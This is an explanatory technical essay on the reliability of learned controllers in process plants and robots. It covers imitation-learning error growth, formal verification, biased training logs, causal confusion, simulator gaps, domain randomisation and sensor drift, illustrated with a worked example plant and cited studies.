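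DAgger needs an expert who can label unfamiliar states, and it lets a half-trained policy run the process. This is harmless in a game but expensive in a chemical plant, where engineers would normally want a simulator. DAgger also covers only the conditions that occur in the training runs. The fading copy would have learned to push harder at 2 if those runs had included a knock to 2, but otherwise the gap would have remained.

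### Continuous commands

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra challenged the view that the error from plain imitation must grow with the square of the task's length. In some tasks with discrete actions, such as choosing the next word of a text, a suitable training objective can keep the error from growing with length at all.

But that result relies on the learner often choosing exactly the same action as the expert. A learner can match a choice like "turn left" exactly, but a learned valve position is almost always slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that such errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

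The paper's main theorem concerns plants that settle by themselves, under experts that keep them stable. Even in this setting, for any method that produces a smooth policy without elaborate randomness, there is a plant on which the error in operation after $H$ steps is at least about $1.05^H$ times the achievable error on the expert's data, up to a ceiling. At 100 steps, the factor is about 130. If the plants may be unstable on their own, the factor becomes $2^H$, and no method that learns only from the expert's demonstrations avoids it in every case.

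The cause is that the demonstrations may not reveal which plant the learner is dealing with. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional plant whose sign is unknown. With the growth factor of the example plant, it would be

$$x_{k+1} = \pm 1.2\,x_k + u_k$$

An expert who knows the sign keeps the state at exactly zero, so the records contain only zeros and are the same for both signs. Suppose the learner guesses "plus" and uses $u = -0.9x$. Errors shrink to 0.3 of their size at each step if the guess is right, but grow by a factor of 2.1 if it is wrong, so that an error of 0.01 exceeds 1 after seven steps. No single gain works for both signs. A policy that switches abruptly or remembers earlier states can still control this small plant, but the theorem for unstable plants uses plants with more dimensions, where such policies also fail.

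Simchowitz and colleagues also ran simulations on a self-settling plant built for their main theorem. As training continued, the imitation error on held-out data fell, but performance in operation worsened. Random commands outperformed every learned policy because they let the plant settle. These are worst cases, and most plants are less prone to this failure, but they show that a falling test error alone is not evidence that the closed loop is improving.

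In the same theory, the exponential growth disappears if the expert's data spread widely enough around the usual path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) shows that experts can create this spread by adding random noise to some of their commands while the system records how they correct the result. This avoids DAgger's repeated rounds of questions to the expert.

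Their other remedy, action chunking, has the policy choose several commands at once and carry them out without reading the sensors in between. This breaks the feedback through which errors grow, but it requires a plant that is stable without control. The example plant is unstable, so an uncorrected error would grow more than fourfold over a chunk of eight steps.

### Proving things about a trained network

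Besides running tests, engineers who have a model of the plant can try to prove that the closed loop is safe from every state in a region. They can attempt this partly because the network is a fixed function once training stops. Trying to prove safety would expose the fading copy, which test scores could not do.

Reachability analysis can check a controller's safety by computing every state the plant can reach from a given set of starting states under the allowed disturbances. If none of those states is unsafe, the controller is safe for those starts. Computing the exact set of reachable states is intractable for nonlinear plants under neural control, so *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) uses a larger set that is guaranteed to contain it. The larger set may include unsafe states that the plant can't actually reach, so the analysis can flag a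 safe controller as unsafe, but it won't miss an unsafe state that the plant can reach.

The extra size can be a serious problem. Under the engineer's law, states between −1 and 1 move to between −0.3 and 0.3. A crude calculation takes the range of $1.2x$, −1.2 to 1.2, and adds the range of the command, −0.9 to 0.9. The result is a next state anywhere from −2.1 to 2.1, because the calculation ignores that a positive state always gets a negative command. Cutting the range into small pieces reduces the error, but the number of pieces multiplies with each state variable, so ten pieces per variable make a million boxes for six variables. Better tools track how the command depends on the state and need fewer boxes, but *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) still describes the most precise methods as scaling poorly.

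Even so, this kind of analysis can find faults quickly. The fading copy can move the plant from a state between 1 and 2 to 2.07, so one step is enough to show that the state may grow. Some fallback controllers use similar predictions during operation to decide when to take over.

Engineers can also train a second network as a Lyapunov function, the energy-like quantity from the previous section that must fall at every step. Training penalises the network at any sampled state where the quantity does not fall. A verifier then searches the whole region for counterexamples and adds any it finds to the training data, and training resumes. The loop ends when the verifier proves that no counterexample remains. For the fading copy with $V = x^2$, the verifier would soon find a counterexample such as $x = 2$.

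*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) makes this search more manageable by using a ReLU network as the Lyapunov function. The network divides the state space into regions with flat sides and is linear (plus a constant) within each one, so the verifier can show that the function is positive throughout a region by checking only its corners. It then checks separately whether the function decreases. In one example, a candidate with eight units divided the space into sixteen regions, and the check found violations in ten of them.

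The method finds these regions more than 150 times as fast as competing tools, but Yarbrough and colleagues prove that verifying this type of function is co-NP-complete. This means that a counterexample is easy to confirm once someone finds it, but no known method is fast in every case at proving that none exists.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, train the controller and the certificate together. Training from a random initialization often fails, so they first train the controller to imitate a linear-quadratic regulator, the conventional optimal controller described earlier. If verification succeeds, it gives a cautious estimate of the set of states from which the plant can recover, and the plant provably returns towards its target from every state in that estimate. The proof excludes a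 small region around the target, where the required decrease in the certificate's value is too small to check reliably.

### The size of system that verification can handle

Most plants in this work are small. Ledesma Martin and Pauli tested an inverted pendulum and a path-tracking system. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) certifies a controller for a magnetically levitated iron ball with three state variables. For plants with random disturbances, *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) finds certificates in three to five dimensions where an earlier method found none. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports success on six systems, but also reports that the computation needed for verification grows rapidly with the number of state variables and can become intractable.

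For large plants made of many connected parts, *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) builds a certificate for each part instead of one for the whole plant.

Another way to handle more state variables is to accept a weaker guarantee. *Scalable Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Control via Koopman Operators* (2026) does this for a quadcopter with 12 state variables and a simulated swimmer with 28. Its method learns a simpler model from data and widens the predicted sets until they cover new trajectories with a chosen probability. This guarantee is again statistical and depends on the new trajectories resembling the old ones.

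A controller that works from camera images is even harder to verify, because verification requires a model of what the camera would show in every state and every kind of weather, as well as a model of the plant.

### When the plant leaves its model

A proof about a closed loop applies to the plant as modeled. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a benchmark for certifying a controller for a two-dimensional quadrotor, where the quadrotor model is itself a small network trained to approximate the quadrotor's motion. A correct proof for this model applies to a real quadrotor only if someone also bounds the difference between the two.

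The same thing happens when a plant changes after verification. Suppose a verifier certified that the flat copy recovers from any state up to 4.5. If the actuator then drops to half strength, the true limit falls to 2.25. The certificate still covers a state of 3, from which the plant will now run away. The proof was correct, but it assumed full actuator strength ($b = 1$), which no longer holds.

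Deterministic control laws have this weakness too, and the remedy for both is to prove the result for a range of plants. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* does this for disturbances up to a stated size. A wider range generally means a smaller certified region, because the controller must work for the worst plant in the range.

Verification answers much of the objection to learned controllers. It gives a network a stated operating region and a list of conditions that someone can check, which a control law designed by an engineer has from the start. But verification works best on small plants with good models, where a conventional controller is often available anyway. It is less useful for the camera inputs and poorly understood processes that lead engineers to use learning.

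### A wrong command that looks normal

Most learned controllers run without such a proof. When the plant moves outside their training data, their output may look normal. Rocha and colleagues point out that a network performs the same calculation on familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and returns an answer either way. They consider an output that drifts towards a constant more dangerous in some respects than one that becomes extreme, because a plausible mid-range value raises less suspicion.

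At a state of 3, the fading copy issues a command of −0.12, which has the right sign and is well within the actuator's limits. In normal operation, that command would be a gentle correction near the target. At the same state, the straight copy would be pushing at full strength, and an operator might well notice an actuator stuck at its limit.

Engineers could check the network's confidence estimate, but that estimate may come from the same data. Disagreement among the networks in an ensemble often serves as a measure of uncertainty. In one of Rocha and colleagues' tests, ensembles gave wrong outputs with low estimated uncertainty for inputs far from the training range.

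The engineer's law also gives no warning when the actuator becomes too weak, but the engineer can check whether $b$ is within its known range. For the fading copy, one line of code could check the equivalent condition, that $x$ stays between −1 and 1. Camera images have no such limits to check, because every pixel can be within its usual range while the image as a whole is unlike anything in the training data.

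## How biased or incomplete training data reaches the controller

The fading copy of the control law failed because its records contained no state beyond 1. Real records have similar gaps, and good operating practice causes many of them. A well-run plant produces repetitive data, and operators try to avoid emergencies. Sensors also have offsets, and simulators omit some of the physics.

### Logs from a well-regulated plant

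Suppose an engineer fits the model

$$x_{k+1} = a\,x_k + b\,u_k$$

to a log of the example plant running under the law $u = -0.9x$. The true values are $a = 1.2$ and $b = 1$. In every row of the log the command is exactly −0.9 times the state, so the two always move together. Substituting the law gives $x_{k+1} = (a - 0.9b)\,x_k$, and from the log the engineer can tell only that the factor in brackets is 0.3. Many pairs of numbers produce that factor:

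| $a$ | $b$ | What the model implies |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 | The plant is unstable and the actuator holds it in place (the truth) |
| 0.3 | 0 | The plant settles by itself and the actuator does nothing |
| 2.1 | 2 | The plant is very unstable and the actuator is twice as strong |

All three models fit the log perfectly. A longer log or random disturbances would not distinguish them, because the command would still be the same multiple of the state. An optimiser that used the second model to save energy would switch the actuator off, and the real plant's state would diverge.

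*Data informativity* (2019) defines data as informative for stabilisation if a single feedback gain stabilises every plant that fits them. Under a law $u = -gx$, the plants that fit the log have the closed-loop factor $0.3 + (0.9 - g)\,b$. The log passes the test because $g = 0.9$, the gain that produced it, makes this factor 0.3 for every $b$. If $b$ could be anything, no other gain stabilises all the plants.

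Industrial logs have a milder form of the same problem. According to *Maximizing information from chemical engineering data sets* (2022), large processes spend most of their recorded time at one or a few routine operating points, and better control has reduced the variation further. *A Bird's Eye View of Nonlinear System Identification* (2019) describes an oil well where engineers had to model the pressure at the bottom from historical data alone. They fitted the dynamics to a period when the pressure was between about 75 and 80 kgf/cm², but immediately afterwards the well ran for 34 days at around 85, where its steady behaviour was quite different. To correct for this, they searched the archive for steady periods at many other pressures and used the averages from those periods to constrain the model.

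*Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (Hu, Zachariah and colleagues, 2025) shows that an ordinary log can be enough to identify a linear plant's parameters, because disturbances alone can reveal them if the controller is complex enough, or the delay long enough, relative to the plant. In the example, the ratio between $x$ and $u$ would no longer be fixed if the controller used the previous measurement instead of the current one.

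### Probing the plant

The direct remedy is to disturb the plant on purpose. If the engineer adds 0.1 to the command while the state is at zero, the next state is $0.1b$. The three models in the table predict 0.1, 0 and 0.2, so one clean measurement is enough to tell them apart. Changing the setpoint also works, as *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) notes for a loop whose controller gain is known.

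On a real plant, disturbances would hide the response to a single small probe, so engineers add a long, random-looking sequence, which reduces product quality somewhat. In simulations by Hu and colleagues, a standard random binary signal often moved the output by more than 25% of its setpoint. Their method uses the latest model to choose each probe so that the output stays within a stated limit, although the output can exceed that limit early on, while the model is still poor. The method produced similarly accurate models while moving the output much less. Even where a delay made probing unnecessary in theory, allowing the output to move by 2% made the estimates converge far faster.

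Bitmead (2025), in *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control*, describes experiments to model a sugar mill in Queensland, where each change of cane variety disturbed the process for 5 to 15 minutes. To produce visible effects, the engineers added random signals of 30% of full scale to the mill's speed and 20% to the flap that lets cane in. Even so, the first model was accurate only for slow changes, because the old, slow controllers were running during the experiment. A faster controller designed from that model performed poorly. The engineers then repeated the experiment with a faster controller running, and the mill adopted a design based on the new model. The information in logged data therefore depends on the controller that was running at the time, and this also applies to data used for retraining after deployment.

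### Rare conditions

Small probes show how the plant behaves near its target but provide little information about emergencies. If random disturbances with a standard deviation of 0.1 push the example plant at each step, the engineer's law keeps the state so close to zero that it goes beyond 0.52 only about once in two million steps. The actuator reaches its limit at a state of 1.11, so the log would contain no sign of the limit.

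Gu, Chitta and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning*, measured what such a gap costs a simulated car. They recorded eight hours of a person driving in a detailed simulator, half on asphalt and half on a mixture of asphalt and ice, and fitted models of the car's motion to the recordings. They then trained steering and throttle policies in a much faster simulator that used these models. For the test, they put the policies back in the detailed simulator, on a 2.8 km race track with seven patches of ice. The table gives the average share of the track that the car covered before losing control, over ten runs:

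| Model of the car used in training | Trained on asphalt and ice | Trained on asphalt only |
|---|---|---|
| Physical model with a learned correction | 83.4% | 40.4% |
| Purely learned (a transformer network) | 58.7% | 19.0% |

Individual runs varied widely, with standard deviations of 13 to 22 percentage points, but this variation is too small to explain the differences. The physical model did not make up for the lack of training data from ice. A policy trained on asphalt with the physical model alone steered most smoothly on the dry track but covered only 29.6% of the icy track.

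With a label identifying the surface the car was on, the best policy covered 28.8% of the track, compared with 83.4% without the label. Gu and colleagues suggest that the labelled policy relied on how the imperfect model behaved on ice, while the unlabelled one had to respond to the car's measured sideways speed and rotation.

The remedy here was to record far more driving on ice than a normal log would contain, because ice is rare in ordinary driving. This is easy in a simulator, but nobody can stage every emergency in a chemical plant.

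### Sensor offsets

An offset in a sensor affects both the training data and the test data, so a good test score does not rule it out. Suppose the example plant's sensor reads 0.5 too high throughout the recording. Even with good probing, the fitted model is then

$$y_{k+1} = 1.2\,y_k + u_k - 0.1$$

where $y$ is the reading. The constant −0.1 corresponds to nothing in the plant. A policy trained on this model adds 0.1 to every command to cancel it, so the reading settles at exactly zero while the plant sits at −0.5.

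If a technician later corrects the sensor, the repair creates a distribution shift. The policy still adds 0.1, and the plant settles at 0.14. A conventional controller with an integral term would also have held the plant at −0.5 while the sensor was wrong, but it would have returned the plant to zero after the repair without retraining.

### The value of untried commands

Reinforcement learning normally corrects its mistakes by trying actions and observing the results. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) rules out this experimentation in production chemical plants because of safety and cost, and argues for offline reinforcement learning, which learns only from historical records.

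Many of these methods estimate a value $Q(x,u)$, the total future reward from giving command $u$ in state $x$ and acting well afterwards. For each recorded step, with reward $r$ and next state $x'$, training moves the estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{u'} Q(x', u')$$

where $\gamma$, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. The maximum covers every possible next command, including those that nobody ever tried in that state. For these, the network can only extrapolate, and the maximum favours whichever command it overrates most. If ten untried commands are all truly worth 10 and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages about 11.5.

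Training then passes the inflated value back to earlier states. An offline policy can't correct its estimate by trying the overrated command and getting a lower reward than expected, as a policy that could experiment would. *HOFLON* (2025), which deals with starting up chemical processes and switching them between products, describes the resulting policies as exploiting value that does not exist. The error also grows during training, according to *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), because the policy increasingly chooses the commands with the most optimistic estimates.

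A log from a well-regulated plant is especially bad for estimating the effects of untried commands, since it may contain only one command for each state. One remedy is conservative Q-learning, which *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobility Robustness Optimization* (2025) applies to mobile networks. This method adds a penalty that lowers the estimated values of commands missing from the log and raises those of recorded ones. A heavier penalty keeps the policy closer to what the old controller did, which makes it safer but leaves less room to improve.

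### Causal confusion

A log can also contain a cue that correlates with the right command but isn't the reason for it. In a log of the example plant without disturbances, each state is 0.3 times the one before, so each command is also 0.3 times the previous one. A policy that receives its last command as an input can match such a log perfectly by multiplying that command by 0.3 and ignoring the sensor.

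Suppose the plant is at rest during operation and a disturbance pushes its state to 0.1. The last command was zero, so the policy keeps sending zero. The state grows by 20% per step and passes 5 after 22 steps. Excitation helps here as well, because disturbing the plant during recording would have broken the link between successive commands.

This failure is called causal confusion, and *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) credits de Haan and colleagues with identifying it in 2019. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the standard example, in which a driving policy receives a view of both the road and the dashboard. The brake indicator lights up whenever the human driver brakes, so the policy may learn to brake because the light is on. A policy that receives the car's speed can similarly learn that a stopped car stays stopped.

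*Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (He, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like the same problem on a real robot arm. The arm had to unplug a fibre-optic connector from a model of a data-centre rack, clean it and plug it back in. It learned each phase from about 100 human demonstrations. The best of six sensor arrangements scored 76% for grasping and inserting combined, over 48 trials. But the policy failed when someone removed a red plastic block that had been in the background during training, or changed how a cable ran along the arm.

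He and colleagues do not report how many trials they ran with these changes, so the result establishes the dependence but not how often it caused failure. They concluded that the vision network appeared to have learned to rely on incidental features of the scene. They worked around this by cropping the images to the work area and holding the cable in place with pulleys. Their earlier system, built from separate vision and motion-planning stages, was also fragile. It was sensitive to lighting, and small changes in the task required a lot of recalibration and reprogramming.

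Other remedies are more general. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) trains a policy while selecting the inputs that matter, and reports better results than both the unmodified policy and domain randomisation. But its image encoder produces 153,600 numbers per image, too many for the method to try every possible selection. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where the human demonstrator was looking. Asking the expert to label new states, as DAgger does, also works but is expensive. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that nobody has shown that specialised fixes for one form of the problem work on another, and still describes the problem as a standing hazard of imitation learning.

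### Physics missing from the simulator

Simulators can supply the emergencies and unusual commands that logs lack, but they also introduce errors. Xu and Tran (2025), in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a standard laboratory system, a cart that moves along a track to balance a pendulum. They trained the same small network in two simulators, one using a detailed model of the equipment and the other a common simplification. The simplified model leaves out friction-like damping and some rotational energy, and treats the motion as linear.

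Both policies balanced the pendulum in simulation. The policy from the simple simulator also balanced it in the detailed simulator, although the cart swung slightly past its permitted 0.2 m. On the real equipment, that policy failed in three of five runs. In one the pendulum fell after 5 seconds, in another the cart ran off the track after about 4 seconds, and in the third the cart drifted off after almost 30 seconds. In the other two runs the pendulum stayed up for more than 40 seconds, but the cart shook constantly. The policy from the detailed simulator balanced the real pendulum and recovered from taps that tilted it by up to about 14°.

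Xu and Tran then calculated how strongly each of twelve physical parameters affected the closed loop. Cart damping ranked fifth for the policy trained without it and ninth for the policy trained with it. The other omitted parameters they ranked had little effect, so they concluded that the missing damping "may be one of the main reasons" for the failures. They did not test this directly by retraining with only the damping restored.

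Leaving out the damping had seemed reasonable because it had little effect on the pendulum without a controller. Designers can't always tell which physical effects will matter before training the policy.

Xu and Tran also simulated both policies on the detailed model from 80,979 starting states. The policy from the simple simulator succeeded from 20% of them, and the other policy from 57%. Xu and Tran chose many of these states close to earlier successes, so the percentages are useful for comparing the two policies but not for estimating the chance of success from a random start.

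A learned simulator can be misleading even when its predictions are accurate. Of the models that Gu and colleagues compared, the transformer predicted the car's motion most accurately, with an error of 0.21 m after one second against 0.33 m for the physical model. But the policies trained with it steered less smoothly in the detailed simulator. Gu and colleagues suggest this may be because the policies had learned to exploit small flaws in the transformer's predictions.

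Combining known physics with learning can reduce such errors. *A novel corrective-source term approach to modeling unknown physics* (2022) tested this on a simulated aluminium smelting cell, with random changes added to the controls because normal operation varies too little. A plain neural network produced wildly wrong values in 27.3% of its long forecasts. Networks used only to correct an incomplete physical model were more accurate and failed less often. The physical model alone never failed this way, but was less accurate over short and medium periods. All the test data lay within the range of the training data, so the experiment does not show how the combined models behave outside that range.

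### Domain randomisation and its limits

Domain randomisation suits parameters that designers do not know exactly. The simulator draws new values for them at the start of each training episode, or every few episodes. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) lists the parameters usually randomised, including masses, friction, actuator strength and delay, sensor bias and outside disturbances. The method also works for classical control laws, and *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026) uses it to design a linear-quadratic regulator.

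*GzDRL* (2026) reports a typical gain from varying parameters during training, for a simulated drone balancing a pendulum. One policy was trained with fixed parameters, and another with the mass, inertia and actuator speeds each varied by up to 10%. Over 1,000 test episodes with varied parameters, the first policy averaged a reward of 440 and the second averaged 643.

However, the designer has to choose which parameters vary and by how much. Suppose the designer of the example plant expects an actuator strength $b$ between 0.5 and 2, and picks a gain of 0.96 because it makes the slowest recovery in that range as fast as possible. The state then shrinks to at most 0.72 of its size at each step. But varying the actuator's strength doesn't protect against delay. If commands also arrive one step late, the loop is unstable whenever $b$ exceeds about 1.04.

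A range can also be too wide. If $b$ could lie anywhere between 0.2 and 5, the weakest actuator would need a gain above 1 and the strongest a gain below 0.44, so no single gain would work. A policy with memory might still work by estimating $b$ from the plant's recent responses.

Experiments on robots show the same trade-off. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three sets of ranges for a walking humanoid. Its forward-speed error was 0.35 m/s with narrow ranges, 0.20 m/s with intermediate ones and 0.27 m/s with wide ones. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) varied only a few parameters, but over wide ranges, because this was easier to tune. Varying the actuator gains brought no clear benefit on the real robot.

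*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends that designers measure the important parameters first and then randomise only around the remaining uncertainty, which narrows the choice of ranges. Even then, the real system may lie outside the chosen ranges, as *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) points out.

### Faults outside the training set

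A policy might still handle changes that its designers did not include in training. Marquis and Farhood (2026), in *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a simulated small uncrewed aircraft. In some training flights, the rudder or one of the two ailerons (the surfaces that roll the aircraft) stuck at one of five fixed angles. Some of the tests used a fault that was absent from training, in which the faulty surface fluttered for 1 to 10 seconds, jumping to a new angle every 0.2 to 1 second.

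All the policies received an exact description of the fault. A plain network got it as six extra inputs. In the other designs, a second network used the description to adjust the main network's internal parameters, by one of two methods called FiLM and LoRA. The table gives the aircraft's largest distance from its path in each flight with a rudder fault:

| Policy | Stuck rudder, average | Fluttering rudder, average | Fluttering rudder, worst flight |
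|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 11.6 m | 79.4 m | 159.9 m |
| FiLM | 9.6 m | 18.7 m | 26.7 m |
| LoRA | 9.7 m | 20.1 m | 29.9 m |

The plain network handled the stuck rudder almost as well as the others, so testing only the chosen faults would barely have distinguished them. It also performed much better with fluttering ailerons, where its average rose only from about 9 m to between 11 and 15 m. Aileron faults were twice as common as rudder faults in training, which Marquis and Farhood suggest contributed to the difference.

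Policies can therefore generalise beyond the faults they trained on, but not reliably. The average error with a fluttering rudder was about 20 m when LoRA's size setting was 32 or 64, but more than 150 m when it was 48. Flutter is also closely related to the training faults, since it affects the same three surfaces. The study did not test faults in other surfaces, such as the elevator, or wrong or late descriptions of the fault.

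### Wrong models in deterministic design

A control law derived from a wrong model can do just as much harm, but the error is usually in a few named parameters with physical meanings. If a fit to the log of the example plant gave $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0$, an engineer would see at once that something was wrong, because $b = 0$ means the actuator does nothing. A network trained on the same log could contain the same error without any single weight that represents $b$.

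For years, one of the sugar mill's controllers relied on a wrong model. It adjusted the flap to regulate the mill's torque, because less cane was expected to mean less torque. Bitmead reports that models fitted to the data repeatedly showed that the flap had almost no effect on torque, which the engineers found hard to believe. The team then switched the feedback off for about eight minutes and moved the flap, and the torque did not change appreciably. The old arrangement had worked only indirectly. When the chute filled, the mill sped up, the higher speed lowered the torque, and the controller responded to the lower torque by opening the flap.

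The false belief was about one effect of one input, so a single experiment could refute it. He and colleagues had no comparable list of assumptions to check, and they could not tell from their policy's design that it depended on the red block.

This advantage is smaller when the model omits something. No values of $a$ and $b$ can represent two steps of delay. Xu and Tran's policy learned the wrong behavior from a simplified model that textbooks use to teach control. Engineers who design conventional controllers from such models usually tune the controllers on the real equipment afterwards, a step that Xu and Tran say controllers trained by reinforcement learning typically lack.

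## How drift builds up after deployment

Engineers who tune a controller on the real equipment fit it to the equipment's condition that week. The plant, its sensors and its materials then keep changing, and the data or model behind the controller becomes outdated. This happens to every controller, but a learned part can make the change harder to notice and correct for.

### Sources and timescales

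The timescales in this table are rough, because they depend heavily on the plant:

| Source of drift | Example | Typical timescale |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor ageing | The membrane of an oxygen probe degrades | Days to months |
| Actuator wear | A pump moves less liquid at the same speed | Months to years |
| Fouling and catalyst ageing | Deposits build up in a heat exchanger | Weeks to months |
| Raw materials | A different ore reaches the mill | Minutes to hours |
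| Seasons | Cooling water warms up in summer | Months, repeating every year |
| Maintenance | A technician tightens a valve | Immediate, though symptoms may take weeks to appear |
| Software updates | A new version filters a measurement differently | Immediate |
| Operating practice | A new shift runs the plant to save energy | From one shift to the next |

Several sources of drift usually act at once. *Passive learning to address nonstationarity in virtual flow metering applications* (Hotvedt, Grimstad and Imsland, 2022) reports that opening a valve in an oil field sends pressure waves through the system for minutes to hours, while the reservoir empties over months to years. Sand also wears down the equipment.

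Maintenance can cause drift as well as correct it. Desborough and Miller's *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring* describes an environmental team that checked valves for gas leaks and tightened the packing, the seal around the moving stem, on any that leaked. Weeks later, operators complained of sluggish valves and oscillating loops, and the control engineer told a technician to loosen the packing again.

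### How feedback hides drift

Suppose the actuator of the example plant wears out slowly, so that $b$ falls from 1 to 0.5. Under the engineer's law $u = -0.9x$, the closed-loop factor $1.2 - 0.9b$ rises from 0.3 to 0.75. A disturbance now takes about 11 steps to shrink to 5% of its original size, instead of about 3. But the plant still returns to its setpoint, and its average deviation from the setpoint remains zero.

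The loss is hard to see in normal operation. If random disturbances with a standard deviation of 0.1 push the plant at each step, the standard deviation of the state is 0.105 when the actuator is new. When $b$ has fallen to 0.75, the standard deviation is 0.117, an increase an operator could easily miss, but the recoverable limit of $5b$ has already dropped from 5 to 3.75. When $b$ reaches 0.5, the standard deviation is still only 0.151, although the limit has halved to 2.5.

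Integral action hides even more. Suppose a steady load also pushes the state up by 0.3 per step, and the controller has the integral term from the earlier windup example. The controller then holds the state at zero with a command of $-0.3/b$:

| Actuator strength $b$ | Average state | Command | Largest recoverable state above the setpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.3 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.6 | 1 |
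| 0.3 | 0 | −1 (the limit) | 0 |

The last column gives the limit for the best possible controller. A chart of the command would show the problem much earlier than a chart of the measured state, which would look normal until the actuator had no capacity left.

The three learned copies of the engineer's law mask the wear in the same way, because they match the law near the setpoint. For the fading copy, whose output weakens outside its training range, the recoverable limit without the steady load falls from about 1.9 to 1.4.

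### When the measurement is learned

Many plants can't measure product quality continuously. Laboratory results may arrive only every few hours, so engineers fit a model, called a soft sensor, that estimates quality from temperatures, pressures and other quick measurements. The estimate can feed an ordinary PID controller.

Suppose no instrument measures the state of the example plant directly. The nearest sensor also picks up the actuator's local effect, as a thermometer mounted close to a heater would, so it reads $z = x + b\,u$, where $u$ is the latest command. When the actuator was new, a model learned from laboratory samples to subtract the command:

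$$\hat{x} = z - u$$

This is exactly right while $b = 1$. When $b$ falls to 0.5, the estimate becomes $\hat{x} = x - 0.5u$. The integral controller still drives the estimate to zero, so under the same steady load the plant settles at −0.25 with a command of −0.5.

The loop now holds the true state steady at the wrong value. The estimate matches the setpoint, so no alarm sounds. The command is also a weaker sign of the problem than before, because its magnitude rises only to 0.5 instead of the 0.6 needed to hold the true state at zero. Only an independent measurement, such as a laboratory sample, would reveal the error.

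But laboratory instruments drift too. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (2022) notes that a soft sensor's apparent error can drop sharply after someone recalibrates the laboratory equipment.

### How fast soft sensors degrade

Most of the detailed plant data on drift predates 2025. Wang and Chiang (2019), in *Monitoring Chemical Processes Using Judicious Fusion of Multi-Rate Sensor Data*, followed a soft sensor that estimated an impurity from nine process measurements at a Dow chemical plant with two distillation columns. The laboratory checked the true value every 12 hours. About 4,000 hours (five and a half months) into a two-year test, both the prediction error and a measure of how unusual the inputs were had passed their limits. A version that updated itself when its inputs changed tracked the laboratory values much better and needed six updates over the period.

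Hotvedt and colleagues used five years of data from 10 wells in a Norwegian offshore field. Their models estimated the flow of oil, gas and water through a valve. They compared six types of model, including a neural network and a physical model with adjustable parameters, and varied how often the models learned from new data. In one case, the models could learn from a flow meter that gave new data on most days. In the other, they had only well tests, which were often weeks apart. The table gives the average percentage error:

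| Update interval | Neural network, flow-meter data | Physical model, flow-meter data | Neural network, well tests only | Physical model, well tests only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12.4% | 18.1% | 40.7% | 21.8% |
| 2 weeks | 10.5% | 15.7% | 31.1% | 20.5% |
| Every new measurement | 3.2% | 4.2% | 31.4% | 17.7% |

The physical model also went out of date. It did worse than the network when there was plenty of data, but much better when there was little. In historical data, a statistical test detected a change in the inputs after two weeks in some wells and five months in others.

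The 3.2% error in the last row depends on frequent readings from a working flow meter, but engineers typically use these models as a backup in case the meter fails. With readings that frequent, using the last reading as the prediction was more accurate than nearly all the models that were updated only every two weeks or every six months.

A soft sensor that is more accurate at first can still drift more when conditions change. *Data-based Design of Inferential Sensors for Petrochemical Industry* (2021) compared several new soft sensors with an existing one that used only three inputs. On random splits of the refinery data, the existing sensor was slightly less accurate, with a typical error of 0.121 against 0.104 to 0.110. But when the unit's operating conditions appeared to change near the end of the test period, all the new sensors drifted away from the measurements, while the existing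 one stayed close.

*Data Quality Over Quantity* reports a 2010 survey of Japanese industry in which the most pressing problem with soft sensors was maintenance rather than accuracy. Over 90% of the sensors surveyed used simple linear methods, so the problem is much older than the use of large neural networks.

Some models go out of date within hours. *Hybrid Edge-HPC Systems for Low-Latency Data-Driven Inference* (2026) trains models on physical simulations that start from live sensor readings. By the time a model is ready, the data behind it is on average more than two hours old, and the model's error against new field measurements grows as the model ages.

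### Recalibration and bias correction

Scheduled recalibration compares a sensor with a known value and adjusts it. In *Not all those who drift are lost*, Hurst, Kalinichev and colleagues (2025) worked with dissolved-oxygen sensors, which drift because of fouling, poisoning and membrane degradation. Their signal is roughly a straight line, $\beta_0 + \beta_1 y$, where $y$ is the oxygen level, so measurements at two known levels are generally enough to find both coefficients.

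Between calibrations, the method uses each coefficient's past values to predict how it is changing. This reduced the mean squared error by more than 20% on average and by up to 90% for a single sensor. Moving calibrations from predictable sensors to uncertain ones, without increasing the total number, reduced the error by up to another 15.7%.

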